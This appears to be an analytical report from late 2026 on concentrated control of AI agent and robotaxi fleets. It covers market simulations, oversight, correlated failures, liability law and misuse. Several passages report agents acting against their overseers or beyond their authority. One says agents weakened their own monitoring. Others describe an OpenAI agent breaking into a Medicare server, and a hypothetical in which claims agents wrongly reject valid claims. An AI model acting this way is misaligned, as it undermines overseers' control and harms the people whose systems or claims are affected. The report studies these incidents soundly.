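| $10,000 | 22 | $2,200 | 90% |
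| $100,000 | 44 | $4,400 | 99% |
| $1,000,000 | 66 | $6,600 | 99.9% |

A company that can use the solution across a hundred times as much business has reason to run only three times as many agents, which raises its chance of success by about ten percentage points. In practice, copies of one model are also not independent. If the model lacks an idea that half of these problems require, its copies will solve at most half of them, however many the company runs.

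Sharp and colleagues cite research in which varied teams of agents did better than larger groups of similar ones. A company might therefore gain more from ten agents on each of three developers' models than from a hundred on a single developer's model, which is another reason to avoid relying on one supplier.

The number of agents a firm has matters more when agents compete directly. If two firms bid for the same contracts and only one has enough agents to prepare a careful offer for each, the other will miss some even if its agents are just as good.

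### A simulated labor market

Chiu and colleagues built a simulation of such a contest, called AI-Work, modeled on websites where freelancers bid for jobs. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or trains in one skill. Its reputation for each type of task is public, but its true skill is hidden. Good work raises its reputation, but each new result reduces the weight of earlier ones, so an agent cannot rely on past successes for long.

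The platform scores each bid by

reputation^0.6 / relative price^0.4

where the relative price is the bid divided by the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 that asks for the full budget scores 0.94. A newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 would have to bid only 41% of the budget to match it. The platform adds some random variation to the scores, to represent clients' different tastes, and then assigns the jobs. Each agent can take jobs up to a fixed capacity.

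Agent markets differ from human markets mainly in capacity. A popular human freelancer eventually has to turn clients away, but an agent can start another copy. Suppose ten clients all rank ten agents in the same order. Every agent gets work if each can take only one job, but the top-ranked agent gets all the work if it can take ten. Chiu and colleagues found that high capacity gave the agents with the best reputations a disproportionate share of jobs.

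The Gini coefficient measures concentration, from 0 when all agents have equal shares to nearly 1 when one agent has almost everything. With 100 agents and a single type of job, it was 0.70. With 64 types of job, each with its own reputation score, it fell to 0.24 because agents could specialise. The agents in this test chose their actions at random, so the concentration came from the market's rules rather than from strategy. The drop measures the effect of variety in the work, not of capacity.

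In a second test, eight language models competed with two agents that followed fixed rules. The leader had 15.0% of the market and the weakest model had 3.7%. The HHI was about 1,160, slightly above the 1,000 for ten equal competitors. But the test limited each agent to three of the 16 jobs in a round, or about 19%. With a higher limit, the leader might have taken a much larger share.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came first, slightly ahead of the company's closed GPT-5. It bid very low, averaging 55% of the budget on the jobs it won, and won 93% of the time. This shows that an open-weight model can compete well on bidding strategy, but not that it does better work, because the main experiments drew the quality of each job from a number representing the agent's skill. The results also cover only models from 2025.

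A model prompted to assess its own skills, study its rivals and plan ahead won 1.5 times the market share of the same model with standard prompts. A deployer can therefore gain an advantage from its instructions even when competitors rent the same model. Agents undercut each other and trained less when the platform published winning prices, but trained more when it tied pay to quality. A company that runs such a platform would therefore have considerable influence over agents it didn't build and doesn't own.

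Chiu and colleagues do not present AI-Work as a forecast of real markets. The simulation reproduces two familiar patterns in employment data, but this is not evidence that its Gini coefficients are realistic. Its agents keep the full price of every job, so taking another job is always profitable. The operator of a real fleet would have to pay for the computing each copy uses, and might not find enough capacity to accept every job. Real clients may also deliberately split their work among suppliers, as the Pentagon now does.

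The simulation also measures shares among agents, not among the companies that run them or train their models, so its Gini coefficient could be 0 even if one company ran every agent.

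## Does concentrated control make fleets easier or harder to oversee?

A regulator can inspect one company with 10,000 driverless trucks more easily than 10,000 companies with one truck each. But the single company holds most of the evidence about how its trucks behave, and one fault in its software could stop all of them. Concentration probably makes routine oversight easier but makes rare, large failures worse. Driverless taxis provide the best evidence so far, because two large fleets have stalled in public.

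### Why a few large operators may be easier to oversee

Because one update can reach every vehicle, a regulator that finds a flaw has to persuade only one company to fix it.

Driverless vehicles also keep detailed records of what their sensors detect and what the vehicles do. A pattern too rare to notice in one small company's records may be obvious in a large fleet's. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a similar point about hiring. If every employer uses the same algorithm, discrimination may be easier to detect and remove, because the results come directly from one ranking. When employers use different algorithms, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first.

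Large operators can also afford specialists and training that a company with twenty cars mostly could not. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 experts on call. By December 2025 it had trained over 25,000 first responders, such as firefighters, to deal with its cars.

### Why they may be harder to oversee

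The company that runs a fleet usually decides who sees its records. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles, including Aurora, Tesla and Waymo, how often their vehicles need help from remote staff. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office.

Even when outsiders get the data, they may need the operator's help to interpret it. California requires companies to count stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo told the state that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the help was necessary. Waymo has the experts and the recordings, so the regulator would depend on it to explain its own figures.

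Fewer employees are also in a position to notice a problem or refuse an unsafe instruction. Ten people supervising 10,000 agents mostly see the cases where an agent requests help. If the software classifies a dangerous maneuver as routine, the agent sends no request and no supervisor sees it. Random checks would catch some of these mistakes if the operator were willing to pay for the checks.

An operator also cannot assume that its own monitoring is complete. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

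Finally, a regulator may hesitate to suspend a company that many people depend on. Suspending one of fifty small taxi firms would inconvenience few passengers, but suspending the only large one could leave a city short of taxis.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, 1% of them need a human each hour, and each case takes six minutes. That makes 100 cases an hour, or ten hours of work, so ten people can keep up. If a shared fault made every agent need help at once, the same ten people would take 100 hours to clear the cases.

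| | Cases | Work created | Time for ten people to clear it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary hour | 100 | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Shared fault | 10,000 | 1,000 hours | 100 hours |

Ten people is the minimum even in ordinary conditions. If the cases are independent, most hours will bring between 80 and 120 of them, so the company would probably want about twelve people on duty.

A hundred companies with 100 agents each would need at least 100 supervisors in total, because each company would need someone available even though it averaged only one case an hour. The large company therefore handles the same routine work with about an eighth of the staff. But if all the agents run on the same software and a fault affects every one of them, the hundred small companies could clear the 1,000 hours of work in ten hours, while the large company's twelve supervisors would need more than 83. If the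 small companies used different software, most of them would not have the fault at all.

These figures are based on a person handling each request separately. If someone quickly recognizes all 10,000 requests have the same cause, one decision may resolve them all. A large operator therefore needs a way to detect a sudden rise in similar requests at least as much as it needs extra staff.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis in early 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. If every car needed help at once and each request took a minute to handle, the last car would wait about 43 minutes.

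### Common-mode failure

In a common-mode failure, a single cause, such as a software fault or a lost network connection, makes many machines fail together. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing each day. If the failures are independent, about 100 agents fail every day. If they all have the same cause, all 10,000 agents fail together about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

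Both cases average 100 failures a day, so a regulator cannot tell from the average failure rate which kind of risk a fleet has. A short trial may not reveal this either, because with the shared cause there is a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 60 days.

Using more copies to check an answer does not help much if they make the same mistakes. Suppose an insurer asks several agents to estimate the cost of a repair and takes the average, and each agent's estimate is typically wrong by $100. The typical error of the average is

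100 × √(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $32 | $44 | $74 |
| 100 | $10 | $33 | $71 |
| 10,000 | $1 | $32 | $71 |

With a correlation of 0.5, increasing the number of agents from 100 to 10,000 gains almost nothing. Copies of one model that receive the same photographs and instructions may have a correlation close to 1, in which case even the first few extra copies help little.

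Hadfield and Koh warn that correlated mistakes could spread through the economy because firms will use copies of the same agents. They give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading programs probably made it worse.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

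The first traffic lights failed around noon and caused the cars little trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to its depot because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and replies slowed down. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and worked faster to park cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

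Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars and report over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says the total also includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Between them, at least three cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

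Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car at one dark signal, but hazardous when hundreds of cars do it at once. The stalled cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, noted that staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently.

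Waymo's response shows the advantage of central control. The company added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there ask for help less often. Every car in the fleet could benefit from both changes. But Waymo made them only after the failure, and they don't prevent failures with other causes. Over the Fourth of July in 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.

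Waymo was better prepared for a storm on November 18, 2026. It tracked the storm in advance, reduced its fleet and then paused its Bay Area service around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down.

### Wuhan and the CrowdStrike outage

Baidu's fleet in Wuhan, China, had a similar failure at about 9 p.m. on March 31, 2026. At least 100 of its Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road, some on elevated highways. The doors still opened, but heavy traffic made some passengers afraid to get out, and a few stayed in the cars for nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) put Baidu's fleet in the city at over 1,000, so the fault may have affected only part of it. There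 were several minor collisions, but police reported no injuries.

Police called the cause a "system failure". According to a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. Here again, the precaution was much less safe when a hundred cars took it at once.

Recovery took far longer than in San Francisco. Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day and resumed it in a few outlying districts around the start of August. FintecDaily (2026) reported that in early September Baidu still had not published the cause or explained its fixes.

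The failure also affected Baidu's competitors. China stopped issuing new driverless vehicle licenses to any company and told cities with such vehicles to carry out safety reviews, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). China resumed licensing in July. A draft national standard completed in June would require driverless cars to handle a lost connection safely without remote help.

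Much larger failures have happened in ordinary software. In July 2024 the computer security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and banks that owned their computers separately and were otherwise unconnected lost systems on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, which took days.

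One common safeguard is to send an update to a small part of the fleet first. This would catch many software faults, but it would not have helped in San Francisco, where the software had worked well until the power failed.

### When many firms use the same algorithm

The CrowdStrike outage affected thousands of separate firms because they all used one supplier. Researchers have studied a similar problem, called algorithmic monoculture, mostly in hiring. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. A shared scoring rule may look like the best choice to each firm, but society may end up worse off than if the firms had used less accurate, independent judgments, because with a shared rule the firms all make the same errors.

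Switching to different models may not make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one dataset, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a larger dataset the figures were 42% and 13%.

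More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Other things being equal, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but if the pattern has continued, today's better models may make even more similar errors.

Jo (2026) objects in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that these measurements depend on what one counts as independent. Hard questions are those many models get wrong, so random guessing may be the wrong comparison. But why two models agree on a wrong answer matters little to an operator that uses one to check the other. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

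They also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. If all 20 used the same model and it always gave the same ranking, it would be 75%.

Hedden and Raghavan think this kind of exclusion matters less than it seems. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will not get a job no matter how many algorithms employers use, and an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They think a stronger objection to using a single algorithm is that it loses the information gained by combining several different judgments. One company could recover that information by building several algorithms into one system, though Hedden and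 Raghavan are unsure how practical that is.

Their main reply does not apply to fleet failures. When one applicant loses a job, another gets it, but when a fault stops a thousand trucks, no others take their place. Many failures at once can also do more damage than the same number spread over a year. A city can easily tow 63 cars over a year, but not in one evening while its firefighters are busy.

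### What outsiders can see

Robotaxi companies have to report more than they once did. When California first allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, the city objected that the state did not require the company to report how often its cars obstructed streets. A 2024 decision later introduced the two-minute rule for counting stops.

The rule did not make the blackout data public immediately. Waymo claimed at a conference with the state regulator on January 9, 2026, that its stoppage data were confidential. Three weeks later it released the figure of 1,593 but reserved the right to withhold such data in the future. It also told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety issue that new rules needed to address.

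The city had less power to get answers. It cannot regulate robotaxis, as one of its supervisors complained at a hearing in March, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's representatives declined to say at the hearing how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff the company had for each car. In its own filing, Waymo mentioned two cars that first responders had to move, but said it could not speculate about the responders' experience. The delayed ambulance and the blocked firefighters came to light at the city's hearing.

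Mandatory reporting has also revealed some of what the seven developers refused to tell Markey. California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show that, about 73 times an hour, Waymo's staff helped a car that had stopped in the state. California doesn't count requests that staff answer within two minutes, so the total number of requests is probably higher.

Markey's office says there are still no federal standards for remote assistance and has announced a bill that would include reporting requirements. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, also argued after the blackout that remote assistance needs regulation. A federal order issued in 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes, but it doesn't cover incidents in which a car blocks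 an ambulance without hitting anything.

Reporting duties for software agents are narrower. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a California law that took effect in 2026 requires developers of advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Neither law requires a regular count of ordinary failures, such as California's count of robotaxi stops. Companies that only use agents have no general duty of this kind, although some industries, such as banking, have their own rules.

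The public is also less likely to notice when software agents fail. Within hours, San Franciscans posted videos of Waymo cars blocking intersections. If an insurer's agents wrongly rejected 5,000 claims, each customer would see only their own rejection and might assume it was an isolated mistake. The developer might not know either if the agents ran on a system it could not see into, as Claude Gov did at the Defense Department.

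A stopped car is easy to define and count. For claims agents, a regulator might instead ask how often staff reversed an agent's decision. But that figure would look best at a company that rarely checked its agents' work, so the regulator would also need someone independent to review a random sample of decisions.

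## Who answers when an agent in a large fleet causes harm?

When an agent injures people or costs them money, they can usually sue the company that was using it. It is less certain whether the developer also has to pay. Liability often depends on what a company controlled or could have foreseen, and several companies may each control part of an agent. Large operators are easier to find and better able to pay than small ones, but they also hold more of the evidence and can afford to contest claims.

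### Two invented cases

In the first case, a carrier owns a driverless truck and subscribes to a developer's driving system. On a Texas highway, the truck changes lanes into a car, and the injured driver has $3 million in medical bills and lost earnings. Investigators trace the crash to a software update a week earlier, which made the system worse at detecting cars in heavy rain, and to a sensor cleaning that the carrier's depot had skipped.

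In the second case, managers at the insurer with 300 claims agents add an instruction to reduce the average cost of a claim. The agents discover that many customers give up when asked for one more document. Over three months, although nobody told them to, the agents reject 5,000 valid claims worth an average of $2,000 each, or $10 million in total.

The table lists what a court might expect each party to have done.

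| Party | Truck crash | Rejected claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing supplier | Probably nothing, unless its own failure contributed | Probably nothing, since it cannot see the claims |
| Developer | Test the update in rain and try it on a few trucks first | Test how the model pursues cost targets and warn customers about the risks |
| Agent platform | Not involved | Provide approval rules and reliable logs |
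| Deployer | The carrier should have cleaned the sensors | The insurer should have given clearer instructions and checked a sample of rejections |

The insurer's customers have the simpler case against the deployer because their policies entitle them to payment, so they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The truck's victim needs another legal basis, and so does anyone who wants to hold a developer responsible.

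### Negligence, product liability and responsibility for agents

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and this causes a foreseeable kind of harm. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

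Suppose that trying an update on a few trucks first costs $200,000. Without this trial, there is a 1% chance of a fault that would cause $50 million in crashes across 10,000 trucks. The expected loss is $500,000, which exceeds the cost of the trial, so skipping it is negligent. For a developer with only 100 trucks, the expected loss would be $5,000, and skipping the trial would not be negligent by this comparison. Courts rarely calculate this precisely, but by the same reasoning, developers with large fleets should take more care over each update.

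Product liability depends on whether a product was defective. In many US states, a person who claims a design was defective must show that a safer one was feasible. The truck's victim could point to the previous version of the software, which detected cars better in rain. The insurer's customers probably couldn't use this law against the developer. US courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, and they have disagreed about whether software is a product.

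For products sold from December 9, 2026, new European Union rules treat software as a product and keep developers responsible for defects in the updates they control. The rules still do not cover purely financial losses.

The third basis is a principal's liability for an agent. An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees cause within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. A business is also bound by agreements its representatives make if they have the authority to make them, or if outsiders reasonably believe they do.

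An AI agent is not a legal person, so courts have tended to treat it as part of the company that uses it. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot was responsible for its own misleading advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

Open-ended instructions make all three kinds of claim harder. Hadfield and Koh give the example of telling an agent to "go make $1 million", which leaves the agent to choose almost every step. They point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for things they could not foresee or avoid. Even strict product liability has exceptions for unforeseeable behavior by customers and for other intervening causes.

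The insurer could argue that it never foresaw the trick with the extra document, but this defense is weak because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A company that tells agents to reduce claim costs should expect some of them to use improper methods. The developer could argue that its model did what the insurer asked and so was not defective.

The limits of an agent's authority are also unclear. An insurer's employee who rejected valid claims to meet a cost target would probably be acting within the scope of the job. If an agent broke into a rival's computers to copy its prices, the insurer could more plausibly deny that it authorized this. Hadfield and Koh expect that lawmakers will have to write new liability rules for AI agents and doubt that users will always be able to set reliable limits on what an agent does.

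### How the operator's size matters

A US carrier that hauls ordinary freight between states needs only $750,000 of liability insurance, a quarter of the truck victim's loss. A carrier with one truck may own little else that could cover the rest. A large carrier or developer could pay the full amount and would be easy to find.

But a large company also has more reason to contest a claim. If a developer faces 200 similar claims of $100,000 each, losing the first could eventually cost it $20 million, while the person suing has only $100,000 at stake. The developer will therefore be willing to spend much more on lawyers. It might also settle strong cases privately and let only weak ones go to trial, which would produce court decisions in its favor.

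Evidence may also be hard to get. In a 2025 trial over a fatal Florida crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Tesla had said it could not find data from the car's computer, and the victims' side had to hire an expert to recover it. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. The insurer's customers would have no equivalent of the car's computer to examine, since the insurer and its suppliers hold all the logs. Under the new EU rules, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume that its product was defective if it refuses.

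Few of the insurer's customers would hire a lawyer to recover $2,000, but concentration could help them. If one insurer's agents rejected all 5,000 claims in the same way, a regulator or a group lawsuit could deal with the claims together.

### The Cruise case

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, shows what can happen when the operator is also the main source of evidence. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. But its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

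Cruise met regulators the next day, when more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the whole video but internet problems may have interfered, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

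The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later. It also recalled 950 cars to change the software.

In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator, and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency for crash reports that left out the dragging. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its settlement with the pedestrian was between $8 million and $12 million, according to news reports. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi service, stopped funding it in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

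The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is very little for General Motors. The suspension mattered far more, although it was not the only reason the service ended. The suspension was fairly easy to impose because San Franciscans could still use Waymo, Uber or a taxi. Suspending Waymo now would inconvenience many more people.

The criminal case concerned a report that people at Cruise had filed, so prosecutors did not have to decide whether a car can commit a crime. Proving intent is much harder when an agent does something wrong that nobody told it to do.

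### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

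OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It did not tell the Australian government until September 10, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

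OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorized access to Australian systems and for its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company named four agencies whose systems the models had accessed in June. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

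OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so it was clear which company was responsible. But it is still unclear whether it broke the law. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). When a reporter asked him in November whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically committed a crime, he did not answer directly (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

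US prosecutors have a similar problem with other break-ins by AI agents, including the one at Hugging Face. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to "knowingly" access a computer without authorization. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, said that even if an agent acted intentionally, it would be hard to attribute this intention to the company. But Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought the department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The FBI's director has suggested that the bureau will concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, which would leave out all the known cases.

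Australia may try to avoid the problem of intent with a "failure to prevent" offence. A developer would be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government has accepted a recommendation to consider this offence and plans a regulator that could penalise companies for reporting incidents late.

But prosecutors would still have to show what steps were reasonable, much as in a negligence case. Michael Duffy of Monash University expects it to be hard to prove fault and to decide which harms were foreseeable, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thinks civil penalties will be more useful. He compares them to workplace safety law, under which unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and only reckless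 conduct can be a crime.

### Rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who are roughly the developers, and to deployers. Providers of AI for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, have to manage the risks and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. Under the proposal, the duties for hiring systems could start as late as December 2027.

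These duties would not fit either invented case well, even if it happened in Europe. The high-risk list includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling claims, and driverless trucks come under separate vehicle rules.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks, a duty the Commission gained the power to enforce in August 2026. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into other organisations' systems (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could begin that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission said only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

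The agents were being tested at the time, and the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins might still count as a failure to assess risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers have questioned whether the law covers this. If it does not, some of the most serious known incidents fall outside Europe's main AI law. Even a successful case would lead to a fine, not compensation for the organisations the agents attacked.

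The United States relies more on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported on December 3 that they had until the end of the month to do so. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work without a common standard. The Accord also does not determine who pays a victim.

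Rules for driverless vehicles assign responsibility more clearly. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, they could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. In the hypothetical truck crash, that owner would probably be the developer, not the carrier. But the Texas law does not determine who pays damages.

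Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, which is not yet fully in force, requires each type of self-driving vehicle to have one authorised company that answers for how those vehicles drive.

### Identity, registration and insurance

Software agents have no equivalent of a license plate, so if one breaks into a company's records or fails to deliver goods it sold, the victim may not know whom to sue. Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company, which would be legally responsible for everything the agent does.

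The main concern about holding an agent's registered owner responsible for whatever the agent does is that this goes beyond most existing law, because it includes acts the owner could not foresee or prevent. The rule might encourage caution, but it would burden small deployers more. A large insurer could absorb an occasional $10 million mistake that would bankrupt a small one, so strict registration might increase industry concentration.

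In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose technical systems that would link an agent's actions to the legal identity of a person or company and give each agent an ID that other systems could check before dealing with it. They also propose ways to report incidents and reverse an agent's actions. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and other colleagues had warned that such measures could reduce privacy and concentrate power in the organisations that collect the data.

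People who run open-weight models could also leave out the ID. Registration would therefore work only if banks, websites and other gatekeepers refused to deal with unidentified agents.

An ID could also carry a record of an agent's past behavior. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should be blacklisted permanently, and warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. If a registry banned one of the insurer's 300 agents, the insurer could also evade the ban by starting an identical copy under a new ID. To prevent this, the record would have to be tied to the model, the instructions and the company using them.

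The other approach Hadfield and Koh consider is to make agents legal persons, as corporations are. People could then sue an agent in its own name, and it would need assets that a court could seize. But companies could use this to limit their own liability. If an agent had $10,000 of its own and caused $3 million of harm, the victim could recover no more than $10,000 unless the law also held the agent's operator responsible.

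Compulsory insurance would help when it is unclear who is at fault for harm an agent causes. A British law from 2018 requires the insurer of a self-driving vehicle to pay the victim first, so the victim does not have to find out whether the software or a dirty sensor caused the crash. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Insurers would also have a reason to charge careless operators more.

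Large fleets are hard to insure if all their agents can fail together. Suppose each of 10,000 trucks has a 0.2% chance a year of a crash that costs $1 million. If the crashes are independent, the insurer expects about 20 a year, costing $20 million, and $35 million would cover almost any year. If instead there is a 1% chance each year of a software fault that causes 2,000 crashes, the average cost is still $20 million a year, but the insurer needs $2 billion available in case the fault occurs.

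In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. A legal cap on insurers' payouts might persuade more of them to offer cover, but the developer, the government or the victims would then bear any loss above the cap.

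## Does concentration make misuse more or less likely?

Misuse is deliberate, whereas OpenAI did not intend its agent to break into the Medicare portal and nobody planned the robotaxi failures. Concentration probably reduces small-scale misuse, because a few operators can screen their customers, but it makes misuse by the people who run the fleets more dangerous. Some evidence supports the first effect. The second is supported mostly by argument, although experiments have tested whether agents obey orders to do wrong, which is an important part of it.

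### Four routes to misuse

An operator's leaders can misuse a fleet they legitimately control, and the mildest form of misuse takes only a line of instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose platform secretly tells it to favor certain sellers, so it passes over a lower price the customer would have preferred. Such an instruction affects more people on a platform with more customers.

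An insider could misuse a fleet without the leaders' approval. A large operator can afford to have a second person check every update, which a firm with three engineers may not do. But an insider who gets past the large operator's checks can reach its whole fleet.

An outsider can also take control. In tests described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents disclosed 124 email records and carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, refusing only those that looked openly suspicious. Suppose 100 small operators run 100 agents each, and outsiders have a 1% chance a year of taking over any one operator's agents. On average, outsiders take over 100 agents a year. If a single operator with better security runs all the agents and its risk is 0.1%, the average falls to 10, but one successful break-in captures all 10,000. The larger fleet would also attract more skilled attackers,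 so its risk might not stay that low.

The fourth route is misuse by many small users of widely available agents, such as criminals who rent a model for a few dollars. Concentration reduces this kind of misuse most clearly. It makes misuse by leaders worse, and it probably leads to fewer but larger incidents of misuse by insiders and outsiders.

### The cooperation argument

The argument for worrying most about leaders is that agents could let them act without the many people they used to need. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone who wanted to do something on that scale had to convince a large workforce that it was good, or at least acceptable, whereas a small group with agents could do it alone.

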